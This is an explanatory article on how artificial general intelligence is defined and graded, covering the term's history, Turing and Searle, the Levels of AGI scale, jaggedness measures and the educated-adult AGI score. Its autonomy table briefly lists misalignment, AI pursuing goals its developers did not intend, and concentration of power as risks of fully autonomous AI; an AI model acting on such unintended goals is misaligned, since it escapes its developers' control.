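# Definitions and levels of artificial general intelligence, and the thresholds at which it is expected to change society

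## What a definition of AGI has to specify

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence with broad, roughly human-level ability, unlike narrow AI, which does one kind of thing, such as playing chess or spotting tumours in X-rays. People use the term to name a research goal, to make forecasts, and to mark the point at which they expect AI to become very dangerous or very valuable, but they define it differently. Some researchers define it in terms of the mental abilities of an educated adult, others in terms of the ability to pick up unfamiliar tasks quickly, and OpenAI (the company behind ChatGPT) in terms of paid work. A system can meet one of these definitions without meeting the others, so whether AGI exists depends on the definition as well as on what AI systems can do.

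A team of researchers reported "sparks" of AGI in GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023, and others disputed the claim. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), the two sides largely agreed about what the model did but disagreed about whether that amounted to general intelligence, which no further test of the model could have settled.

### Where the term comes from

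AI research began in the 1950s with the aim of building machines with something like human intelligence. Pei Wang's online introduction *Artificial General Intelligence* (2007, still updated) describes how the early projects failed and how most of the field turned, in the 1970s and 1980s, to special-purpose solutions for single problems. Many of the researchers who later adopted the term "AGI" use it to mean what "AI" originally meant, with "general" added because "AI" had come to refer to narrower work.

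The earliest known use of the phrase "artificial general intelligence" is in Mark Gubrud's *Nanotechnology and International Security*, written for a 1997 nanotechnology conference. Gubrud argued that self-replicating factories and advanced AI could set off an arms race too fast for anyone to control. By AGI he meant systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", can reason with general knowledge, and can be used in place of a human mind in almost any industrial or military operation. His examples included running a mine, flying an aeroplane and planning a battle.

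AI researchers got the term from Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI laboratory DeepMind. In *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, Ben Goertzel recalls that around 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on powerful, broadly capable AI and needed a title. He thought the provisional one, "Real AI", was too controversial, so he emailed friends for suggestions. Legg, who had once worked for him, proposed "artificial general intelligence". *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper that Legg co-wrote, dates the suggestion to 2001 and adds that Legg did not know of Gubrud's work. Goertzel was not especially fond of the phrase, and has since conceded that the word "general" is problematic because every real system will be better at some kinds of task than at others.

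Goertzel and Pennachin's book *Artificial General Intelligence* was published in late 2006 with a copyright date of 2007. In its opening chapter, *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, Pennachin and Goertzel required more of AGI than Gubrud had. It had to solve complex problems in many domains and also control itself, "with its own thoughts, worries, feelings, strengths, weaknesses and predispositions". A small research community formed around the term, with its own conferences from 2008 and a journal from 2009. The community never agreed on a definition and did not think it had to. Wang and Goertzel later wrote that the precise definition of AGI is part of what the field studies.

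OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which doesn't require worries or feelings. *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, a September 2026 article by George Musser, describes how much the meaning has changed since. OpenAI was suggesting at the time that its new model Astra might already qualify. By some of the older definitions, AGI arrived several years ago, but many people now use the word for AI far above the human level, or for AI that is conscious.

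### Ability and consciousness

The idea that consciousness is a separate matter goes back to the mathematician Alan Turing. Turing (1950) began *Computing machinery and intelligence* with the question "Can machines think?" but almost immediately replaced it with a game, because he thought looking for the ordinary meaning of "think" would end in something like an opinion poll. In the game, a man and a woman sit apart from an interrogator, who sends them typed questions and tries to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator. A machine then takes the man's part, and the test is whether the interrogator is wrong as often as before. In the version most people know as the Turing test, the interrogator tries to tell a machine from a person.

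Pennachin and Goertzel regarded passing Turing's game as sufficient for AGI but not necessary, since a program without a body has no reason to be convincing about having the flu, just as people could not convincingly impersonate a pocket calculator. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2024) deny that it is sufficient either in *Position*, a Google DeepMind paper that reviews nine earlier definitions of AGI. Language models already pass some versions, and the test often measures how easy people are to fool. Turing's decision to judge a machine by what it does has lasted.

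The philosopher John Searle thought that this decision left out the mind. His paper *Minds, brains, and programs* (1980) distinguishes weak AI, the claim that computers are useful tools for studying minds, from strong AI, the claim that a computer with the right program literally has a mind and understands things. To argue against strong AI, Searle imagined himself locked in a room, knowing no Chinese, with batches of Chinese symbols and a rulebook in English. The rules tell him which symbols to send out in response to the ones that come in, and they identify symbols only by shape. Unknown to him, the incoming symbols are a story and questions about it, and his replies are answers as good as a native speaker's. He does everything a computer does when it runs a program, but he still understands no Chinese.

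One reply is that the man is only part of a system, and the whole system, including the rulebook and scratch paper, understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and do all the calculations in his head, so that the whole system was inside him, and he would still not understand a word. Philosophers still disagree about whether this answer works.

Most definitions of AGI don't depend on whether Searle is right. Even if he is, the room answers questions about Chinese stories as well as a native speaker, so it meets any standard based on capability for that task. Likewise, Gubrud wrote in *Nanotechnology and International Security* that his systems need not be "conscious", so long as they could do the job. Morris and colleagues add that scientists have no agreed method for finding out whether a machine is conscious, so nobody could apply a definition that required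 consciousness. "Strong AI" and "AGI" are therefore different ideas, although the futurist Ray Kurzweil used "strong AI" to mean roughly AGI. Goertzel and Pennachin objected that the phrase already had Searle's meaning in philosophy, and that its opposite, "weak AI", seemed insulting to the people who had built the existing systems.

### The choices

*The Relativity of AGI* (Angshul Majumdar, 2026) argues that "this system is AGI" is neither true nor false until the speaker specifies a set of tasks, how much each task counts, a measure of performance, and a limit on resources such as time, computing power and tools. This seems right, and existing definitions usually leave out at least one of the four.

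A definition of AGI has to specify which tasks the system must be able to do. "General" cannot mean every possible problem, since mathematicians have proved that no program can solve some of them, such as deciding whether any given program will ever stop running. Most definitions therefore use the tasks people can do. But Pennachin and Goertzel observed that human intelligence is "not all that general". People estimate probabilities badly in the abstract, for example, and much better when the same problem is presented as a familiar social situation. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) argues that if humans are specialists, a definition that takes them as the model of generality is inconsistent, and that imitating them is too small an ambition for AI anyway. This is a stronger objection to the word "general" than to using the human range of tasks as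 a yardstick, since that range only has to be wide and testable.

In practice, the tasks come as a benchmark, a fixed set of problems with a rule for scoring the answers. Language models learn from enormous amounts of text, and if that text includes a benchmark's answers, a model can score well because it has already seen them. A held-out test guards against this by keeping its questions private.

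A definition of AGI also has to specify which people a system is compared with. Evaluators often report a percentile, the percentage of a comparison group that the system outperforms. The group's own results, on the same tasks and under the same conditions, are the human baseline. Burnell and colleagues propose a representative sample of adults who have at least finished upper secondary school. Morris and colleagues compare a system only with adults who have the relevant skill, so they would compare its English writing with that of fluent, literate English speakers. The choice of group can change the result greatly. Most adults cannot translate Finnish, so a program that translates it badly would outperform most of the sample Burnell and colleagues propose but do worse than nearly every translator. Majumdar objects that "human" is not a well-defined comparison group, because people differ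 so much in schooling, culture and access to tools. Specifying the sample addresses much of this problem, but the result then holds only for that sample.

A definition also has to specify whether strengths can make up for weaknesses, because AI systems tend to be far better than most people at some tasks and far worse at others. Majumdar gives formulas for two options, both of which draw tasks at random from whatever mix the definition specifies. The first measures generality as the average score, E[Π(τ)], where Π(τ) is the system's score on task τ. Under this measure, great skill at algebra can make up for very poor planning. The second uses the highest score θ that the system reaches on at least a fraction 1 − δ of the tasks, where δ is the share of tasks on which it may fall short. Under this measure, a very high score on one task does not make up for a low score on another. Morris and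 colleagues prefer a requirement of the second type but do not fix the share of tasks that must meet the threshold. They expect it to be very high but probably below 100%, since individual people are uneven too. If scores on different tasks were unrelated, the chance of one person beating the median on all of a hundred tasks would be one in 2<sup>100</sup>. Abilities are correlated to some extent, so the real chance is higher, but hardly anyone could meet a requirement to be above the median at everything.

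A definition of AGI also has to specify whether physical work counts. Gubrud's examples of mines and aeroplanes suggest that he meant to include at least the control of machinery, and the "coffee test", a well-known proposal by the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, requires a robot. Most definitions don't require physical abilities. Morris and colleagues count physical skill as adding to a system's generality but don't require it, though they allow that a system might need experience of the physical world to succeed at some mental tasks. The choice is harder for definitions based on paid work, because so much of that work is physical, and they have to specify whether jobs such as cooking and plumbing count.

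A definition of AGI based on economically valuable work has to specify whether a system must be deployed to do that work or only be able to do it. For example, a system might be able to do an accountant's job even though the law forbids it to sign accounts and no firm has bought it. Morris and colleagues hold that potential should be enough, because requiring deployment makes the verdict depend on regulation, custom and caution as well as on the machine. This is persuasive for a definition of ability. But someone who cares mainly about effects on society has good reason to look at deployment, since accountants don't lose work to a program that nobody uses.

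The last choice is whether to test the language model alone or the whole system built around it. A bare language model takes in text and produces text. Companies surround it with a harness, software that gives it instructions, memory and tools such as a web browser. Burnell and colleagues favour testing the whole system, partly because developers often don't disclose how the pieces fit together and partly because the whole system is what people use. They admit that this has the odd consequence that a system can count as more intelligent when it is given a new tool, as if a person became more intelligent when handed a calculator. And if a system can look up the date of a battle online, a test meant to measure its memory for history may measure its ability to search instead. They argue that the people in the human baseline should at least have the same tools.

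### One system, three verdicts

Suppose a benchmark has 100 held-out mental tasks and compares scores with those of a representative sample of adults. A system scores at the 75th percentile on each of 80 tasks and at the 10th on each of the other 20, all of which require it to remember what happened in an earlier session.

If strengths can offset weaknesses, the system's score is its average percentile, 0.8 × 75 + 0.2 × 10 = 62. That is above 50, so the system counts as AGI by this measure.

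If a definition of AGI requires median performance on nearly all tasks but allows failure on one in ten, the system's score is the highest percentile it reaches on at least 90 of the 100 tasks. That is the 10th percentile, so the system is far from AGI by this definition. Raising its 80 best results to the 99th percentile would not change this score, but allowing failure on one task in five would raise it to the 75th percentile.

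An employer may instead want to know whether the system matches people who do these tasks for a living. The results don't show this. Most adults have never drafted a contract or repaired a database, so outperforming the median adult at such tasks is weak evidence that the system matches lawyers or engineers. Until someone recruits those professionals and tests them on the same tasks, we can't say whether the system meets a definition that uses them as the comparison.

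These evaluators are all being reasonable, and they agree on how the system performed. Suppose an engineer then adds a file where the system saves notes between sessions, and this raises its score above the median on the 20 memory tasks. The evaluator who said no must now say yes if the definition covers the model together with its harness, but must still say no if it covers only the bare model.

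## Levels of AGI by performance and generality

If AGI is defined by a single pass mark, a small disagreement about testing can become a dispute about whether AGI exists. Grading systems on a scale makes such disputes less stark. Morris and colleagues proposed an influential scale in a paper posted in November 2023 and presented in 2024 at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. They grade a system on performance (how well it does a task compared with people) and generality (the range of tasks on which it reaches a given standard). Google DeepMind has since used the scale in its safety planning. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) covers systems at Level 4 and leaves superintelligence for later.

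### Six principles

Morris and colleagues drew six principles from the definitions of AGI they reviewed. One is that a definition should concern what a system can do rather than how it does it. Another is that a system able to perform the required tasks should count as AGI even if it has not been deployed.

"Levels of AGI" also argues that a definition should require cognitive tasks but not physical ones. In the paper, cognitive tasks include metacognitive ones, such as learning a new skill, knowing when to ask for help, and working out what people believe and want. The paper treats learning as essential because no developer can prepare a system in advance for everything people will ask of it.

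A definition of AGI should include both generality and performance. Most people would not use the term for a chess program that can beat every human player but do nothing else, or for a chatbot that attempts any task but often gets it wrong.

The tasks should have ecological validity, a term from psychology for how closely a test resembles real life. They should also be tasks that people value, whether for economic, social or artistic reasons. Many existing benchmarks fit these criteria poorly and are popular partly because a computer can mark the answers. Morris and colleagues suspect that complex, open-ended tasks will make better tests, even though people may have to judge the results.

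Finally, a definition should describe the stages leading to AGI as well as AGI itself. The model is a scale that SAE International, an engineering society, devised for self-driving cars. It runs from Level 0, where a person does all the driving, to Level 5, where the car needs no driver under any conditions. Such a scale lets regulators discuss a partly automated car without first agreeing on whether it "drives itself".

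### The levels

The AGI scale also runs from 0 to 5. At each level, a system is either narrow, meaning it does one clearly defined task or set of tasks, or general, meaning it does a wide range of non-physical tasks, including metacognitive ones. The examples date from 2023.

| Level | Performance | Narrow systems | General systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | Not applicable | Calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay |
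| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | SHRDLU, a rule-based program from 1971 | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa, Google Assistant | None |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly; the image generators Imagen and DALL-E 2 | None |
| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue (chess), AlphaGo (the board game Go) | None |
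| 5: Superhuman | Better than all humans | AlphaFold (protein structures), Stockfish (chess) | None; such a system would be artificial superintelligence (ASI) |

Level 4 was originally "Virtuoso", and some papers still use that name.

Levels 2 and above compare a system with adults who have the relevant skill. Level 1 compares it with unskilled people, so that level covers a wide range of ability. A program that translates Finnish better than 40% of translators falls short of Level 2 (Competent) and gets the same rating as one that can translate only a few phrases.

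"Human-level" is a misleading description of Competent AGI because the system is compared with people skilled at each task. It would match the median translator at translation, the median programmer at programming and the median lawyer at drafting contracts. No person can do such a wide range of tasks at even an ordinary professional level.

Morris and colleagues do not always use their own comparison group. They rate DALL-E 2 as Expert because its images are better than most people can draw, which is a much lower standard than the 90th percentile of illustrators. They call all their ratings approximate because they did not propose a benchmark that could produce exact ones.

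"Levels of AGI" also uses DALL-E 2 as an example of a system that may perform worse in use than in tests. DALL-E 2 was so hard to prompt well that a market developed for prompts written by skilled users. The paper suggests that the system had Expert ability but may have been only Competent for most users.

A general system's level is the one it reaches on most tasks, though it may perform much better on some. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues judged the leading language models to be Competent at short essays and simple programming but only Emerging at most other tasks, including mathematics and getting facts right, which made them Emerging AGI overall. They wanted developers to publish each new model's levels on different tasks, partly because the order in which a system acquires skills can matter for safety. A system that became very good at chemical engineering before it became good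 at ethical reasoning might be dangerous even at a fairly low overall level.

The scale can also be used to compare other definitions of AGI. Morris and colleagues place OpenAI's definition, which is based on economically valuable work, roughly at Exceptional AGI. They think Competent AGI best matches many of the others, including Legg's description of a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do.

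### How many tasks are "most"?

A Competent AGI must reach the 50th percentile of skilled adults on "most" cognitive tasks, but Morris and colleagues don't specify what share counts as "most". They expect it to be very high, yet in the same paragraph they let a system earn a level by passing the majority of a future benchmark. They mention 90% only as an example of the kind of rule they hesitate to set.

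The choice can move a system by two levels. Suppose that a benchmark has ten tasks, and that a system scores at the following percentiles of skilled adults:

99, 97, 95, 92, 91, 90, 70, 55, 40, 20

If "most" means 60% of the tasks, the system's level depends on its sixth-best score, which is 90, so it is an Expert AGI. If "most" means 80%, the level depends on its eighth-best score, 55, and the system is a Competent AGI. If "most" means 90%, the level depends on its ninth-best score, 40, and the system is an Emerging AGI, like ChatGPT in 2023.

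Morris and colleagues also leave open whether metacognitive tasks should be compulsory. If the system's worst task is learning a new skill, and a Competent AGI has to pass that task, the system is an Emerging AGI under all three rules.

The result also depends on how the tester divides up the tasks. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* makes a broader objection to performance-based definitions: a result is only as general as the set of tasks behind it, and the party making the claim chooses the set. Suppose a developer replaces its system's best task, mathematics, with eleven branches of mathematics, and the system scores at the 99th percentile on each. The system now reaches at least the 55th percentile on eighteen of twenty tasks, so under the 90% rule it rises from Emerging to Competent even though its abilities have not changed.

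Morris and colleagues partly address this by calling for a "living benchmark" that keeps gaining new tasks, including ones that testers add. They also say that testers can refute a claim that a system has reached a level by finding tasks that people can typically do and the system can't. This would make it harder for a developer to choose only tasks that its system does well. But a single failure can't refute a claim that allows for one failure in ten, so someone still has to set the share of tasks that a system may fail.

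*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* raises the more basic objection that no system with finite resources could do well at such a vast range of tasks. The paper proposes instead to measure how quickly a system adapts to new tasks. The objection is strong if "most cognitive tasks" covers everything anyone might think of, but weaker against a finite benchmark, especially one that already tests the ability to learn.

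Cost may be the bigger obstacle. To show that a system performs at the 99th percentile of lawyers, testers would need several hundred lawyers, since only about one in 100 would be that good. They would also need similar numbers of programmers, translators and so on. In Google DeepMind's 2026 test protocol, Burnell and colleagues avoid this cost by using one representative sample of adults for every task, but they give up the comparison with professionals.

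### Measuring unevenness

A single level leaves out most of the information in those ten scores. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposed that developers also report how uneven a system's abilities are. It treats the level as a floor of general ability, with spikes of greater ability above it.

Their method first converts each of the system's scores into a distance from the human average:

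z = (x − μ) / σ

Here x is the system's score on a task, μ is the average human score, and σ is the standard deviation of human scores, which measures how much people differ from one another. They suggest capping z, for instance at 3 and −3, so that one enormous score doesn't swamp the others. The jaggedness index J is the standard deviation of the system's own z values across N tasks:

J = √[(1/N) Σ(z − z̄)²]

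where z̄ is the average of those values. A system that is equally far above people at everything, or equally far below them, has an index of 0.

Two tests of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro illustrate the calculation. On the AIME, a mathematics competition, the model scored 13.2, against a human average of 6.24 with a standard deviation of 3.5, which gives z = 1.99. On ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles, it scored 41%, against a human average of 64.2% with a standard deviation of 22.8, which gives z = −1.02. With only two tasks, J is half the difference between the two z values, or about 1.5. The later Gemini 3 Pro did better on both tasks, with z values of 2.29 and 0.47, and was also less uneven, with a J of 0.91.

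The mathematics score in this example is relative to people who entered a difficult competition, while the puzzle score is relative to a more ordinary group. If that ordinary group had also taken the mathematics test, both models would almost certainly look more uneven.

### Levels of autonomy

Morris and colleagues added a separate scale for autonomy because a system's capability doesn't determine how people use it. For each level, they give examples of the risks it introduces.

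| Autonomy level | Who does what | AI that makes it likely | Example risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | A person does everything | None | No new risks |
| 1: Tool | A person controls the task and automates routine parts | Competent narrow AI | Loss of skills; disruption of established industries |
| 2: Consultant | AI does substantial work, but only when a person asks | Expert narrow AI; Emerging AGI | Over-trust; radicalisation; targeted manipulation |
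| 3: Collaborator | A person and an AI work as equals | Expert narrow AI; Competent AGI | Treating AI as human, including one-sided relationships; rapid societal change |
| 4: Expert | AI leads, and a person guides it or does parts of the work | Expert AGI | Society-wide ennui; mass labour displacement; decline of human exceptionalism |
| 5: Agent | AI acts with full autonomy | Exceptional AGI; ASI | Misalignment (AI with goals its developers did not intend); concentration of power |

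People can give a more capable system more autonomy, but they may choose not to. Even when cars can drive themselves everywhere, learners will need to practise and enthusiasts will want to drive. A narrow system generally has to reach a higher level than a general one before it can play the same role, because a general system's performance varies between tasks. An Emerging AGI may already be Competent or Expert at the task someone wants done.

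In some areas, autonomy has arrived earlier than the table suggests. Morris and colleagues expected fully autonomous AI to come with Exceptional AGI. But *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), which describes current models as not yet general enough to be AGI, lists among AI's achievements a system that autonomously found nearly a thousand security flaws in Linux, a widely used operating system, confirmed them and drafted repairs. Great strength in one area seems to be enough for a high degree of autonomy there.

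### Where the scale places social change

Morris and colleagues write in the caption of their table of levels that Competent AGI "may precipitate rapid societal change once achieved". Their autonomy table also lists rapid societal change as a risk of AI that works as a collaborator, a role they expect with Competent AGI. They place mass labour displacement one level higher, at Expert AGI, and associate the most extreme risks, including threats to human survival, mainly with Exceptional AGI and ASI.

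If this is right, society could start to change quickly before machines displace workers on a large scale, so something other than unemployment would have to drive the change. "Levels of AGI" does not say what that would be. It says only that Competent AGI "may" bring rapid change, and it gives no argument or data for placing that change at the 50th percentile rather than the 30th or the 80th. It does give a short reason for tying job losses to Expert AGI, which is that machines would by then be able to substitute for human labour in more and more industries.

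Two features of the scale make the claim harder to defend. A system can be a Competent AGI without being deployed, so the claim needs a further assumption about deployment. The threshold is also unclear because "most" is undefined. The system with ten scores has reached it under the 80% rule but not under the 90% rule.

By 2026 the lead author, Morris, had become less committed to a single threshold. In their paper on jaggedness, Morris and colleagues write that very uneven systems with the right strengths could transform society long before AGI. But they also think systems with an Emerging floor are less likely to have large effects, however great their strengths, because using those strengths requires some minimum of memory or planning. These claims are in tension, and the paper has no evidence on how high the floor needs to be. It leaves open whether a system with a Competent floor and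 the right strengths could cause changes that the original scale assigned to higher levels.

They also suggest that a very uneven system may mostly complement workers, who would still have to do the tasks it does badly. A more even system might have little effect on jobs until it became better value than human labour, and then replace people quickly.

Genewein and colleagues also doubt that one level would mark the transition, because they expect a series of large changes if AI keeps improving after it matches people. Even the first of these changes may not come at Competent AGI, since its timing depends on how economies adopt new technology, which the scale doesn't address.

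### Is generality enough?

In *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, Google vice president Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Stanford computer scientist Peter Norvig argue that the key property of AGI is generality, and that language models had it by October 2023. They point out that earlier systems did only the tasks engineers had trained them for, whereas language models can discuss any topic that people have written about online and do many kinds of task, in dozens of languages. Some also handle images and sound. Most importantly, a user can describe a new task in a prompt, with or without examples, and the model can often do it.

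They compare these models to ENIAC, a computer from 1945. ENIAC was slow, unreliable and hard to use by later standards, but people recognise it as the first general-purpose electronic computer because its users could program it for different kinds of calculation. They expect people to look back on the models of 2023 in the same way. The models had many flaws, such as inventing court cases, but in their view a flawless system would be a superintelligence, and it makes no sense to require that of AGI.

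Morris and colleagues reply that generality must be accompanied by performance. If a model can attempt mathematics and programming but isn't reliably correct, they don't think its generality is valuable enough yet. They classify Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's view as a definition of Emerging AGI.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernie Davis responded more sharply in *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated* (2023), accusing them of changing the standard for AGI. The usual idea of AGI included reliability, and the models of the time could not multiply five-digit numbers or consistently follow the rules of chess. Marcus and Davis also argued that having many uses does not make something intelligent. Scientists developed the World Wide Web to share papers, and it later proved useful for shopping and training AI, but nobody considers it an AGI.

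The examples of failure are now out of date. Genewein and colleagues note that by 2026 an AI system had produced hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in one batch, many with proofs that a computer could check. The objection about the web was never very strong, since the web doesn't do the tasks itself. The point about reliability is stronger and exposes a weakness in the comparison with ENIAC. A slow computer still reaches the right answer eventually, but a system that is often wrong may be useless for a task no matter how many other tasks it can attempt.

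Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, too, rely on performance as well as generality. Their boldest claim is that language models can "perform competently" at nearly any measurable information task that people can do and can put into words. "Competently" is a standard of performance, but they never say how high it is. If it means as well as a typical skilled adult, their claim was false in 2023. If it means well enough to be of some use, the claim was much more plausible, and their disagreement with Morris's team is mostly about how well a system must perform to count as AGI.

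Some people still support the lower bar. In a *Nature* commentary covered by Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues argue that current systems are generally intelligent by reasonable standards. The writer Robin Sloan makes the case in terms similar to Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's in a January 2026 post quoted by Willison (2026). Sloan argues that "general" is the important word because every earlier landmark in AI was a system with a single purpose.

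This is a reasonable way to describe how language models differ from AlphaGo. It is less useful for anticipating social change, because we can't use a threshold that AI crossed by 2023 to predict which later system will have much larger effects.

### Five grades of generality

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig would remove the performance requirement from the scale, or at least lower it. Another criticism is that the scale measures generality too crudely, with five grades of performance but only two categories of breadth. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) argues that breadth comes in degrees, and that people need to know how general a system is to forecast its effects. It proposes five grades of generality, with a zero for systems that can't do anything, and rates four systems.

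| Grade | What the system can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| G.1 | One specific task, with no transfer even to closely related ones | AlphaGo |
| G.2 | A set of closely related tasks | Waymo's self-driving car |
| G.3 | Tasks in several domains that need different cognitive abilities | ChatGPT-3.5; Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools |
| G.4 | Tasks in the majority of human cognitive domains | None rated |
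| G.5 | All human cognitive tasks in all domains | None rated |

The grades separate systems that the original scale groups together. AlphaGo and a self-driving car are both narrow on that scale, but the car has to plan a route, avoid obstacles and obey traffic laws, while AlphaGo only plays Go. The upper grades also add steps between a chatbot useful in several domains and a system that can do everything people can.

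But Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe the grades with phrases such as "operate successfully" without saying how well a system has to perform. ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet get the same grade, although Claude was the more capable system. They differ in their ratings for autonomy, ability to affect the world, and the complexity of the goals they can pursue, which Kasirzadeh and Gabriel assess separately.

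One reply to their criticism is that Morris and colleagues already define generality as a range, and the two columns only simplify it. A tester could report the range directly. The system with ten scores reaches the 90th percentile on 60% of its tasks, the 50th on 80%, and the 20th on all of them. These three figures give more information than either "Competent AGI" or "G.4", and they don't depend on how anyone interprets "most". But they don't provide a single threshold, which people often want for laws and forecasts.

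Kasirzadeh and Gabriel are more cautious about the effects of generality than the caption about Competent AGI. They draw on research into general-purpose technologies, which many industries can use. Such a technology changes society only if, besides being broadly useful, it keeps improving, spreads through the economy and leads to further inventions. They add that many people expect fully general AI to do these things.

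### Superintelligence

At the top of the scale, Morris and colleagues define ASI as a general system that outperforms 100% of humans on a wide range of tasks. It might also have abilities that no human has, such as decoding thoughts from brain signals or communicating with animals. A claim to outperform everyone can be easy to check when the best players are well known, as in chess, but for most tasks nobody knows who the best person is or how well that person would do on the test. It is also hard to put a margin of error on the highest score in a sample, as Burnell and colleagues point out.

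Level 5 compares a system with individuals, but Genewein and colleagues require ASI to outperform large groups of experts on virtually all tasks that people care about. As a rough guide, they imagine tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years. An ASI would have to reliably outperform this group in perhaps a tenth of the time or less.

The imaginary experts have only the technology and knowledge available in 2010. Without a limit like this, the standard would rise whenever people got better tools, and in the extreme case the experts could meet any challenge by building an ASI and asking it for the answer. Comparing an ASI with a group makes sense because a single ASI might consist of millions of copies working in parallel.

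A system can qualify as an ASI under one definition but not the other. If it were better than every living scientist at every part of scientific work, but made slower progress than a whole research field, it would be an ASI under Morris and colleagues' definition, at least in science, but not under Genewein and colleagues' definition.

Nobody could run the test with the imaginary experts. The closest real evidence comes from problems that an entire field has failed to solve. In October 2026, for example, AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how long computers need to solve certain logic problems, as the computer scientist Lance Fortnow reported that month in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. Many earlier results had relied on the hypothesis. The proof had passed a computer check, and researchers found simpler versions within days. But this success covers one task,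 and an ASI would have to succeed at virtually all tasks.

Genewein and colleagues also consider a definition based on human obsolescence, under which a system is an ASI if it does as well alone as with the help of a large group of people. They think this might be a much higher bar, since people working with a very capable AI might be able to contribute something for a long time. They decided against it partly because it could suggest that people would no longer be needed. Even if people could not improve the system's work, someone would still have to use it to produce things that people want.

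They place AGI much lower, at roughly the ability of a single median human on most cognitive tasks, which they equate with Competent AGI. A system that performed at expert level, but no higher, across a broad range of tasks would fall between their AGI and their ASI. They say it would arguably already be a form of superintelligence, presumably because no individual is an expert in so many things.

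But Competent AGI requires matching the median skilled adult, which is a higher standard than matching the median human. Suppose one adult in ten can program, and all of them score higher on a programming test than anyone who can't. A system at the 20th percentile of programmers then outperforms the 90% of adults who can't program and a fifth of the other 10%, which puts it at the 92nd percentile of all adults. If all ten tasks in the earlier example were skills as uncommon as programming, the system would be well above the median adult on each, even though the 90% rule makes it only an Emerging AGI. Morris and colleagues had the skilled-adult standard in mind when they wrote that Competent AGI might bring rapid societal change.

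## AGI as the cognitive abilities of an educated adult

To count as Competent AGI, a system must match skilled people at most cognitive tasks. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, October 2025) requires less specialised skill, because it compares a system with one kind of person. It defines AGI as AI that at least equals "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult", where versatility is the breadth of a person's abilities and proficiency is their depth. Dan Hendrycks, who works at the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, wrote the paper with 32 co-authors. They include the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio; Gary Marcus, who had rejected the claim that AGI arrived in 2023; and Kevin McGrew, a psychologist who helped develop the theory of human abilities behind the definition.

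The standard is what educated people can commonly do, not the combined knowledge of all of them. It leaves out physical skills and professional know-how. To measure AI systems against this standard, Hendrycks and colleagues took a list of the mental abilities that psychologists have identified in people and checked whether a system has each one. The result is an "AGI score" from 0% to 100%, where 100% means AGI.

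### Where the list of abilities comes from

The list comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, named after the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll. Most major intelligence tests now follow this theory. It grew out of about a century of factor analysis, a statistical method for explaining why scores on different tests are correlated.

Researchers give many people a wide range of tests and calculate the correlation between each pair. The correlations are nearly always positive, so people who do well on one test tend to do well on the others. In 1904 Charles Spearman proposed that a single general factor, g, lay behind this pattern. In its simplest form, a person's standardised score on test i is

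x<sub>i</sub> = λ<sub>i</sub>g + e<sub>i</sub>

where the loading λ<sub>i</sub> says how strongly the test depends on g, and e<sub>i</sub> is whatever is peculiar to that test. If g were the only thing that tests had in common, the correlation between any two would be the product of their loadings. Suppose a vocabulary test and a history quiz both have loadings of 0.7. Their correlation should then be 0.49. If it turns out to be 0.7, the two tests must share something besides g, and the analyst adds a second factor, in this case something like acquired knowledge.

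Psychologists repeated this over many sets of tests and arrived at a hierarchy. *The Catastrophic Paradox of Human Cognitive Frameworks in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2025) describes it as having g at the top, nine broad abilities (such as reasoning about unfamiliar problems) below it, and about 70 narrow abilities at the bottom.

### The scores of GPT-4 and GPT-5

Hendrycks and colleagues derived ten domains from the broad abilities, each worth 10% of the total. They scored OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025).

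| Domain | What it covers | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | From recognising letters to composing text | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | From arithmetic to calculus | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Solving unfamiliar problems | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Holding and changing information in mind | 2% | 4% |
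| Long-term memory storage | Retaining new information | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling knowledge fluently and accurately | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Understanding and producing images and video | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm, music | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Doing simple mental tasks quickly | 3% | 3% |
| Total | | 27% | 57% |

A third of GPT-5's 30-point gain came from sight and hearing, which the tested version of GPT-4 didn't have. Another 13 points came from mathematics and reasoning. In reasoning, GPT-5 got full marks for deduction, planning and working out what other people know, and half marks for finding the rule behind a pattern. It got no marks for adaptation, tested by a card-sorting task in which the player has to infer a hidden rule from being told "right" or "wrong".

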